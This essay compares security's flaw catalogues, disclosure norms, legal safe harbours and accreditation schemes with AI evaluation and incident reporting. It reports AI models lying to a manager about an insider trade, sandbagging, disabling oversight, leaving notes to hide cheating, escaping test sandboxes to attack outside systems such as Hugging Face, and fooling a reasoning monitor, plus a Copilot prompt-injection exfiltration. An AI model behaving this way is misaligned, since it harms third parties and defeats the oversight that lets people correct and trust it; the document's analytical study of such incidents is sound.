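Some AI flaws fit the existing lists. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, send out a company's internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and gave it a number, CVE-2025-32711. Since 2024, CWE has also had an entry, CWE-1427, for programs that put untrusted text into a language model's instructions, a flaw similar in form to SQL injection. These entries work because the flaw is in a product that its maker can change.

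Three organisations have built vocabularies specifically for AI. MITRE's ATLAS lists the steps of an attack. It takes most of its stages, such as reconnaissance, from ATT&CK and adds stages for gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. Case studies illustrate the steps, including one on how users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat abuse in 2016.

NIST AI 100-2, revised in 2025, is closer to a textbook. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of the model's life cycle. For models that classify or predict, the main types are evasion (altering an input to fool the model), poisoning (corrupting its training data) and privacy attacks (extracting that data). For generative models it adds misuse, where the attacker gets past restrictions to obtain harmful output.

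OWASP, a volunteer organisation for application security, publishes lists of ten risks. Its 2025 list for language models starts with prompt injection, in which text that a model reads changes the model's behaviour. A separate list for AI agents followed in December 2025. The order of the risks reflects contributors' judgement, not measured frequency.

| Vocabulary | What one entry describes | Where a jailbreak belongs | Misbehaviour without an attacker |
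|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A step in an attack | A technique of its own, separate from prompt injection | Outside its main purpose |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A type of attack | Direct prompting attacks | Outside its subject |
| OWASP, language models | A risk in an application | A form of prompt injection | Partly: misinformation, excessive agency |
| OWASP, agents | A risk in a system that acts | Mostly under hijacking of the agent's goal | Partly: rogue agents |

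A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. If one team reports twelve prompt injections and another reports none, both teams may have found the same twelve jailbreaks but classified them using different lists. This is the NFS problem again, and it is fairly easy to fix because somebody could write a translation table between the lists in an afternoon.

The last column is a harder problem. ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 assume an adversary with a goal. OWASP's "excessive agency" doesn't. It covers damage from a model with too many tools or permissions, or too much autonomy, whatever caused the malfunction. A company can respond by removing a permission, without knowing why the model behaved badly. But the category describes a mistake by the application's developers and leaves the model's behaviour unclassified.

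### Trying to record a lie

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an Apollo Research test in which GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio. While under pressure to improve its results, the model received an insider tip about a merger. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often made the trade anyway and then gave its manager a different reason. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the case is simple enough to use for testing security's systems for naming, categorizing and scoring flaws.

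| Field | The MOVEit flaw | The trading agent's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Product | All versions before five listed fixes | GPT-4 with one set of instructions, tools and pressures |
| Defect | Unchecked text in a database command | Unknown |
| Type | CWE-89 | No clear CWE entry; OWASP's "rogue agents" comes closest |
| Score (CVSS 3.1) | 9.8 | 7.5 or 2.2, depending on the scorer's assumptions |
| Method | T1190, T1505.003 | No good match in ATT&CK |
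| Remedy | Install a fixed version | Retrain the model or change its instructions, then test again |

The lie can get two different scores because scorers can answer the same CVSS questions differently. One scorer might reason that anyone can reach the model over the internet, that it lied without help, and that a false report does high damage to integrity, which gives a score of 7.5. Another might treat the model as an insider that already had an account, needed unusual conditions, needed its manager to believe it, and falsified only one message, which gives 2.2. CVSS has no rule for choosing between them because its questions are about an attacker who exploits a system, and here the system itself lied.

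CVE is hard to apply to AI for a different reason. Its numbering authorities decide whether two problems need separate numbers by asking whether each could be fixed independently. For MOVEit, they could tell from the code. Nobody can identify the part of GPT-4 that produced the lie, or say whether the same part would produce a lie about a medical test. Sinha and colleagues contrast ordinary flaws, which tend to come from isolated mistakes such as a wrong access setting, with AI failures, which can start in particular pieces of training data and appear much later. A record of the lie would describe only a symptom, and several such records might share a cause without anyone being able to tell.

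Results also vary between runs. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that an attack's success rate is specific to one session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it, so they suggest averaging over repeated runs. If a model lies in 5% of runs, a tester who tries 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no lie (0.95²⁰), and one who tries 60 times still has about a 5% chance. Two honest testers can therefore disagree about whether the behaviour exists, which rarely happens with a flaw like MOVEit's once both have the same version and the same instructions.

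The variation makes a fix hard to confirm. An administrator can install a listed version of MOVEit and repeat the attack to check that it fails. A developer can retrain a model until it stops lying in the trading test, but the model may still lie in a different test, or may only have learned to recognise this one. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade with little progress on a general fix. They propose recording an unpatchable weakness as a class, as CWE does, and each working attack as a separate flaw, as CVE does. This is sensible for jailbreaks, where a developer can block one prompt and admit that others will work. It is unclear what the separate flaw would be when a model lies in the trading test, since there was no attacking prompt to block.

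Context is the biggest obstacle to recording AI flaws in a shared catalogue. Apollo's researchers varied the pressure on the model, the apparent risk of getting caught and the instructions it received, and these changes affected how often it misbehaved. Software flaws depend on context too, but usually in ways an administrator can list, such as whether a feature is switched on. For the trading agent, the relevant context included the tone of an email from its manager. Leaving such details out of a record would make it wrong about other settings, but including all of them would limit it to a single transcript.

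ATT&CK works better when a model's misbehaviour looks like an intrusion. An investigator could classify the malicious package in the PyPI incident as a supply chain compromise and the leaked credentials as the use of valid accounts. A defender could prepare for both without knowing that the intruder was a model. But these categories would not record how the model interpreted the evidence that its target was real, which was the reason people called the incident misaligned.

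### Names for misaligned behaviour

Apollo's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke and colleagues, 2024) sorted behaviour by what the model did. Its categories included switching off oversight, copying what the model believed were its own weights, secretly altering data, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. These names are useful because a tester can describe what would count as each in a given simulation. But what counts depends on the simulation, so two organisations can both report sandbagging after measuring quite different things.

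The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader. It merged categories from dozens of earlier frameworks and records whether a human or an AI caused a harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. One of its subdomains covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. Researchers at MIT have used the scheme to sort reports of AI incidents. It is good for showing which kinds of harm receive attention, but much too coarse to tell whether two evaluators saw the same behaviour. Whoever sorts an incident also has to decide, often from a news report, whether the AI acted intentionally.

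*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) borrows from psychiatry to describe 32 disorders of AI systems. The comparison has some merit, because psychiatrists also classify conditions whose causes they don't know. But a diagnosis can be mistaken for an explanation. A developer who reads that a model has a named disorder knows no more about how to correct it than one who reads the transcript.

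OWASP comes closest to putting misalignment into an ordinary security list. Its 2025 guide to threats against agents has an entry for misaligned and deceptive behaviour, and its later list of ten has one for rogue agents, which leave their intended role and act harmfully or deceptively. Security teams already know OWASP, so these entries could spread faster than terms coined by researchers. But each entry is so broad that it could cover both a model that flatters its user and one that sabotages its successor's training.

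The most regularly used categories may be those built into testing software. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, one model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested, and another scores the transcripts on dozens of qualities, including deceiving the user and undermining oversight. Anthropic has used such scores in reports on its own models, and AISI has built tests with the tool. CVE also spread through the tools that adopted its numbers. But users can edit Petri's definitions, which are instructions to the scoring model, so a deception score of 3 out of 10 from one laboratory may not mean the same as a 3 from another.

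Nobody has counted how many organisations use each scheme, but none is nearly as widely used as CVE. Evaluators mostly name behaviours in their own reports, as vendors named flaws in 1998. Mann and Christey advised listing flaws first and classifying them later. This approach suits AI well, provided that entries are presented as observations, not defects. An entry could have a number, a short description, the exact model version, the test setting, the number of runs and how often the behaviour appeared. Another evaluator can try to repeat a finding such as "Hid the reason for a trade from its manager in 30 of 50 runs" without accepting any theory of why models lie.

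Such an entry would need more than the two fields that Mann and Christey asked for, and many outsiders lack the access needed to complete it. Somebody would also have to rerun a sample of the tests, because a language model can invent a convincing transcript as easily as one invented JFrog's 54 flaws. NVD's analysts have fallen behind even though describing a flaw mostly takes some reading. Checking one claim about a model's behaviour could take hundreds of runs, and the developer may already have withdrawn the system.

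## Reporting flaws and incidents, and legal protection for those who find them

Any list of flaws depends on people who report what they find, and those people need someone to report to and some protection from lawsuits. Computer security had an emergency contact point within weeks of the Morris worm, but legal protection took more than thirty years and is still incomplete.

### From the Morris worm to FIRST

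On 2 November 1988, a worm written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, began to spread. He had intended a harmless experiment. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes how computer scientists across the United States worked for two days to stop the worm, mostly by phoning and emailing people they knew. At times they wondered whether a fix someone had sent was another virus, or whether a caller was really from MIT.

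DARPA, the defence research agency that sponsored the internet, then set up CERT/CC so that help would not depend on knowing the right people. The Defense Department announced the centre on 6 December, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week its manager had found four part-time staff. Some early staff had no security experience, so they answered the phones, wrote down the details and passed them to experts. Callers didn't know the person who answered, so they had to trust the centre itself. One of its founders told Communications of the ACM that the aim was to create a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

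A single centre wasn't enough. In 1989 a worm called WANK infected machines on another network, and scientists at different sites analysed it separately. Small errors in their analyses kept them from realising they all had the same worm. The following year CERT/CC and ten other teams formed the association that became FIRST. An existing member had to nominate each newcomer, and two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. Applicants also had to explain whom they served, whom to contact and how they communicated securely. Members got to know one another at closed technical meetings, which usually ended with dinner.

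Vouching became harder as the field grew. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, 23 of them commercial, and a task force worried that competition and client confidentiality would stop companies from sharing what they knew. Slayton and Clarke think this concern faded, partly because many early responders moved into private firms. Distance remained a problem. Japan and Korea both had national teams in 1996 but did not join FIRST until 1998, and much of the system stayed regional.

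Close social ties were useful to early incident responders because their job was to warn and help one another. Critics fault AI evaluators for such ties, so AI may need separate organisations for incident response and evaluation.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Most of the industry eventually settled the 1990s fight over full disclosure with a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor acknowledges the report, ideally within days, and checks whether the flaw is real. If it is, the vendor starts writing a fix, someone requests a CVE number, and the two sides agree on a publication date. On that date the vendor releases the fix and credits the finder, who can then publish the details.

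A publication deadline gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the vendor 90 days. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix.

A flaw that affects many vendors needs a coordinator, because the first company to publish a fix also shows attackers how to target the other vendors' customers. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses. Vendors met in secret at Microsoft that March and released their fixes together on 8 July, with CERT/CC's help. The technical details leaked about two weeks later, but administrators could already install the fixes.

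AI companies now also use their models to find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's policy on reporting these flaws allows it, in certain circumstances, to inform CERTs or CISA without the vendor's consent.

### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report flaws. The company making the offer publishes what it covers, usually pays the first person to report each valid flaw, and pays more for severe ones. Netscape offered a bounty for its web browser in 1995, and the practice spread after Google and Microsoft adopted it.

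In 2016 the US Defense Department ran a bug bounty called Hack the Pentagon. About 1,400 people registered, and some 250 submitted at least one report. The department found 138 reports valid, new and eligible, and paid roughly $75,000 for them, an average of about $540 each. It paid only for those reports, not for time spent looking, so more than a thousand of the people who registered earned nothing.

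Bounties are cheap for the buyer, but they reward only discoveries. A penetration tester who works for a week and breaks nothing still gets paid, and the client still learns what the tester tried. If nobody claims a bounty, the system may be sound, or the bounty may have been too low to attract skilled researchers. This difference matters in alignment evaluation, where finding no deception after a careful search is one of the most useful results an evaluator can produce.

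### From threats to a policy against prosecution

For a long time, someone who found a security flaw could handle it properly and still face legal trouble. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, lets companies sue, and has no exception for research. A jury convicted Morris under it in 1990. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, with only narrow exceptions for researchers.

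Legal threats were often enough to stop researchers from presenting flaws as planned. In 2001 the recording industry warned Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that a paper on defeating music watermarks could bring a lawsuit under the copyright act. Felten's team withdrew it from one conference and presented it at another that summer. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped three MIT students from giving a DEF CON talk about flaws in its fare cards. A judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended.

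Copyright law changed first. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant temporary exemptions every three years, granted one in 2015 for good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, and a broader one in 2018. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the computer-crime law in a case about a police officer who had misused a database.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers. The department's definition of good faith covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. People who demand money from the computer's owner in return for silence don't qualify.

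The policy came 36 years after the act. A later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or private companies. Many vendors therefore add their own safe harbour, a promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules of their disclosure programme.

### How an AI researcher can lose access

A person can test an ordinary program by installing it at home. Testing a commercial AI model usually requires an account on the company's servers, under terms of service that generally forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The company can close the account without going to court. In late 2023, the image-generation company Midjourney suspended Reid Southen, a film artist who had been testing whether its model would reproduce frames from well-known films.

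*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules. It also asked them to protect these researchers from account suspensions, with independent bodies helping to decide who counts as a researcher. More than 300 people signed a letter in support.

Only the promise about accounts has no model in security law. When researchers asked for a copyright exemption for AI testing in 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against it. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

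Companies do have reason to be cautious, because they often can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker by reading the prompts, and a blanket promise would protect anyone who claimed to be doing research. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends narrower safe harbours, which would cover good-faith research and auditing only if auditors follow established best practices. That would suit professional evaluators but do less for someone like Southen, who belonged to no auditing organisation.

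### Who gets the report when several models share a flaw

The older security procedure of telling the vendor about a flaw before publishing it can work for AI. In 2023 researchers found a way to make ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published their findings 90 days later.

Reporting a flaw to one company works less well when the flaw is in many models at once. Prompts that get past one model's safeguards often work on others, so a finder who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed. To address this, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours at the companies, and a shared coordination centre that would pass each report to every developer it might concern.

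No such centre has a general mandate. A finder can write to each company separately or ask CERT/CC, which in April 2025 published a single note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several major companies. CERT/CC is the nearest thing to a common recipient, but no developer has to answer it by a fixed date. Kaminsky's vendors could meet in one room, but thousands of people may have modified and republished an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), so the centre would also struggle to reach everyone.

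Company bounties cover only some of these flaws. OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report security flaws, but when its bounty opened in 2023 it excluded most problems with the content of model outputs, because they were rarely separate bugs that could be fixed directly. Companies have since paid for reports of some of these problems. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions. A company can check a reported jailbreak by putting the questions to the model, but it would be much harder to write a payment rule for reports that a model deceived its developers.

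### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI models had entered or attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. All three had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came three days later. Its investigators made the connection on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) published a first account the next day. OpenAI also told the vendor about the software flaws its models had exploited, as coordinated disclosure requires.

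OpenAI had missed earlier signs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team opened an incident after agents overloaded an internal server. The responders didn't know how much the agents were communicating, so they repaired the server and the tests resumed. Like the scientists who fought the WANK worm, the teams each saw part of the problem, and no one combined what they knew.

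OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July, had found three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything and might never have known if Anthropic had not told them.

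That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting files for METR, before METR's investigation had properly begun. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

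AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving its research systems, and contained it within about an hour. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, the victim | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | AISI's security team |
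| Why the models had internet access | They broke out of a closed test environment | A configuration error left it open | The testers had allowed it |
| Who investigated | OpenAI, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research | Anthropic, its test supplier Irregular and METR | AISI |
| What they published | A first account in July; a technical report and a separate METR and Redwood report in August | Accounts in July and September; one full transcript | A 35-page technical report |

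The public posts filled much of the role that a response network would fill in security. Anthropic learned from an announcement by OpenAI, a competitor, that it should check its own tests. If OpenAI had not made that announcement, the January incident might still be unreported.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

OpenAI did not disclose another case. In September 2026, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for future disclosures.

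The rules appeared on 16 September. As Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

- A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within twelve.
- A larger investigation, usually a complex case involving third parties, takes longer.

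An employee who thinks the teams were wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. This is sensible, given that Anthropic had to correct its July account in September. Security, legal and disclosure obligations can delay the release of details.

The first six reports included a model that invented earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures, and models that left themselves instructions to hide their cheating. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both are right, some of the behaviour went unnoticed for months.

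OpenAI's framework gives the company much more control than coordinated disclosure does. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw and tires of waiting can publish it after 90 days. Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether a case qualifies and which deadline applies, and the cases most likely to involve outside victims have no fixed deadline. The formal process also starts with an employee, although outsiders exposed the wiki posts.

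Legal reporting requirements cover only some incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU's code of practice gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Those reports go to regulators, not the public, and thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki don't clearly fit any of the categories. OpenAI's framework covers misbehaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, when a warning is most useful, but it is voluntary and applies to only one company.

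### Written scope, and the rules AI testers lack

Before a penetration test, the client signs a document listing the systems the tester may attack, the allowed methods and hours, and the people to call if something breaks. The signer must be entitled to give that permission. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers who had broken into a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county disputed its right to do so. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

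By that standard, the AI tests were badly prepared. Anthropic's prompts never listed the systems that the models were allowed to attack. Out-Law reported that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access but did not explicitly tell them what they were prohibited from doing there. No contract between a developer and its test supplier could have authorised an attack on a third company.

Anthropic has since adopted the practices listed in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow them too. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should confirm this before each evaluation. Every prompt should define the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the test environment. A monitor should watch the model's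 reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of scope.

Testers should also check that each exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up has a strong reason to look for one outside the exercise. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

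Written scope is a weaker control on a model than on a human tester, who can lose a job or go to prison for ignoring it. One OpenAI agent's reasoning described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion went ahead. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models still misbehaved in roughly 30%. Monitoring can also fail. A monitor that judged the PyPI incident from the model's reasoning accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Keeping a model within scope therefore has to depend mostly on isolation and a monitor that can block actions, rather than on a signed agreement as in penetration testing.

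Anthropic's practices are conditions for its own partners, and other developers can ask for less. No common rule requires AI testers to have someone independent check the isolation before a dangerous test, or to tell a system's owner by a set deadline that a model has entered it. The Justice Department's policy protects research designed to avoid harm, so it is unclear how it would treat a tester whose model accidentally attacks a stranger's system.

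Victims also have no obvious contact. Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose model had broken in. Everyone who runs such tests could be put on a contact list and required to answer when a victim asks whether the model is theirs. This would require very few resources, and FIRST was already asking its members for emergency contacts in 1992.

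## How security accredited testing firms and made buyers require them

A client who hires a penetration-testing firm usually can't tell a careful test from a careless one, because both may end in a report that lists few flaws. Certifying individual testers only partly solves this, because the client is buying the work of a whole firm, including how it sets the scope and who checks the report. With accreditation, a body that knows the subject judges the firm for the client. Governments and card companies went further and required certain buyers to use only products and services that such a body had approved. The US government did this for software, the card companies for security scans of online shops, and the British government for penetration tests of its own systems.

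The US programme has two columns in the table because commercial laboratories took over most of its testing around 2000.

| | Orange Book (US, from 1983) | Common Criteria (US, from about 2000) | Payment card scans | CHECK (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | Defense Department | An international group of governments; the vendor lists its product's claims | A council of five card brands | National Cyber Security Centre |
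| Who tests | Government evaluators | Commercial laboratories | Scanning companies | Private testing firms |
| Who pays the tester | The government | The product's vendor | The shop | The system's owner |
| Who checks the tester | The NSA supervises its own programme | A government body reviews each result | The council, using test sites | The centre, by sampling reports |
| What follows a failure | A lower rating or none | No certificate | The shop fixes the flaws and orders another scan | There is no pass mark; the client gets a list of flaws to fix |

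### Why Orange Book ratings came late

By 1970 the US Air Force wanted computers that could hold secret files and still serve users without security clearance. The Defense Department first paid contractors to build such systems, then decided in the late 1970s to rate commercial products instead. It opened a centre at the NSA in 1981 to rate them and published the criteria in 1983, in a document known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. The criteria sorted systems into classes from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. A C2 system had to make users log in individually, let them control who could read their files and record what they did. From B1 upwards, the system also had to enforce secrecy labels, whatever its users wanted.

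*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes years of argument over what the criteria meant. Lipner had reviewed them before publication and later worked at Microsoft. An early draft named real systems as examples of each class, but the published version did not. The evaluators had not written the criteria, so they had to work out for themselves which parts of a product needed protection. IBM's RACF had been a draft example of class C2, but in 1984 it earned only C1, apparently because a new file could contain remnants of a deleted one. Evaluators and vendors argued on a shared online forum, which collected more than 2,500 entries. One from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant".

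Writing documentation also took time. The Orange Book required little design documentation at the lower classes, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding much more because they couldn't understand the products without it. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't help their own programmers.

Meanwhile, vendors kept working on their next versions. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and received its C2 rating in December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 replaced it. From 1984 to 1991, the programme completed only 24 evaluations, including second evaluations of some products. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92", and the yearly total reached 17 in 1994. Systems in the higher classes never attracted enough customers, and Digital Equipment cancelled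 its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market.

### The move to commercial laboratories

The NSA didn't charge vendors for its evaluators' time, so vendors could ask for more evaluations than its staff could complete. Vendors who sold abroad also needed a second evaluation in Europe. The Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998) describes the solution, a joint effort by the NSA and NIST to "commercialize" evaluations at the lower classes. Vendors would pay accredited laboratories to evaluate their products, and the two agencies hoped that other countries would accept the results. The agencies approved the first four laboratories in August 2000, according to the NSA's *NIAP Approves First Private Industry Testing Labs for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2000). By 2006 there were ten approved laboratories.

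These laboratories used the Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced the Orange Book and its European equivalent. A laboratory checks a vendor's written claims about what its product does for security. A certificate therefore shows that the product met those claims, not that it is secure. From July 2002, US agencies could normally buy security products for national security systems only if the products had passed this or a similar evaluation.

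GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), by the US government's audit office, found that vendors, laboratories and agencies all saw benefits in the programme. Evaluations uncovered flaws, vendors fixed them, and some vendors improved how they developed software. But nobody had measured whether the programme worked, and the delays had continued after evaluations moved to private laboratories. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) reported that agencies often found only older versions of a product on the approved list, and that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved.

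According to Lipner, researchers who looked for flaws in commercial software from the late 1990s found that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. This was general experience, not a controlled comparison, and some of the evaluated products were widely used and attracted a lot of attention. Still, the US scheme concluded in 2014 that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost, and limited them to narrow tests of specific features. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) quotes a panellist on the old C2 ratings: "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

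### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Five card brands, including Visa and Mastercard, formed the council that writes security rules for businesses that handle card data. A shop has to show its bank that it follows these rules by regularly filling in a questionnaire and, every three months, having an approved company run an automatic scan of its website from outside. For most online shops, that scan is the only outside examination. Only businesses with more than about a million card transactions a year may also need a visit from an approved assessor, who interviews staff and inspects databases.

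Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested how good these scans were in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020). They built a realistic online shop and planted 35 flaws in it. Six concerned stored data, which an outside scan can't see. Of the other 29, the council's rules required a shop to fix 26. The researchers then ordered scans from six companies as an ordinary customer would. After each scan, they fixed only what the company demanded and ordered another, until the company certified the shop.

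| Scanning company | On the council's approved list | Price | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| B | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| C, which uses B's scanning system | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| D | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| E | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| F | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Every company certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Company B charged six times as much as company C for the same result. None found the planted SQL injection flaws, the type that CL0P exploited in MOVEit. The shop's logs, which recorded up to 147,000 requests from one scan, show that the scans did test for such flaws, but they are hard to find from outside.

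Some of the other failures were not due to technical difficulty. All six companies noticed that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database. The council's guidelines treat this as an automatic failure, but only A and D failed the shop for it. The other four reported it as minor and issued the certificate anyway.

In May 2019 the researchers also checked 1,203 live websites that took card payments, using a tool that looked for 17 of the flaws without disrupting anyone's business. On 86% of the sites it found at least one flaw that the rules required them to fix, and on 43% it found two or more. By far the most common of these flaws, on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. This can let a thief steal card numbers, but it is less alarming than a database open to the internet, which the researchers found on 5% of sites.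 They also assumed that the sites had passed their scans but couldn't confirm it. The planted flaws are therefore stronger evidence against the scanning companies.

The questionnaires don't make up for weak scans. The longest version has 340 questions, and a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of them. The accuracy of the other answers depends on the shop's honesty and competence. The experiment didn't cover the on-site assessors, but their approval hasn't always meant that a company was secure either. In 2013 thieves took 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, which counted as compliant at the time.

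The council told the researchers that it tests scanning companies on its own sites, which it keeps changing so that the companies can't learn which flaws to look for. It also warns companies or removes them from its list when customers complain, but a shop that gets an easy certificate has little reason to complain. Some scanning companies forbid customers to publish comparisons of their performance, which is why Rahaman and colleagues didn't name the companies. A shop owner who wanted the most thorough scanner would have trouble identifying it.

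### CHECK and CREST

*A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025) explains that British public bodies must use a firm from the CHECK scheme to test systems that hold classified data. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs the scheme and assesses people and firms. To join, a firm submits two recent test reports, according to The Cyber Scheme, an exam provider. Its testers need security clearance and a professional title. The title became compulsory for team leaders in March 2025 and for other team members a year later.

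NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) also covers how firms do the work. Testers must confirm whenever possible that a flaw is real, rate its risk to that particular client and propose a fix. The report has to mention any restrictions the client imposed. If a client insists on a test that won't reveal much, the firm must say so and record its advice. Firms may use automatic scanners but can't hand over the output without interpreting it.

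The NCSC receives firms' reports, except those on systems classified SECRET or above, which clients keep available for it. The NCSC approves the firms and also reads random samples of their client work throughout the year. Some clients dislike this, and the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) assures them that the NCSC won't "name and shame" anyone.

The CHECK scheme's design is sensible, but there is no public evidence of how good its testers are. The NCSC shares its assessments only with the firm assessed, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of CHECK firms with others. According to the guide, the NCSC has also not assessed any firm's ability to analyse specialist technology such as industrial control systems. Buyers have to check that for themselves, even though a careless test of these systems can hurt someone.

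CREST is a non-profit membership body, founded around 2006, that accredits testing firms and examines individual testers. Its technical certificates count towards the qualifications that CHECK requires. In August 2020 someone posted hundreds of files online, including notes on CREST's exams. Some of the files carried the name of NCC Group, a large security company and CREST member. CREST at first told reporters that the exam material was old and no longer in use, according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*. It then suspended two exams for up to a month, as Vumetric's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020) reported.

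The investigation took a year. *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) reports that 25 of about 400 files caused concern. CREST concluded that NCC Group employees had broken its code of conduct twice between 2012 and 2014, by discussing an exam improperly and by writing notes based on the exams. It held the company "vicariously responsible" and imposed new requirements, but did not expel it. NCC Group stressed that the investigation found no evidence that the company had known about the breaches or that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage.

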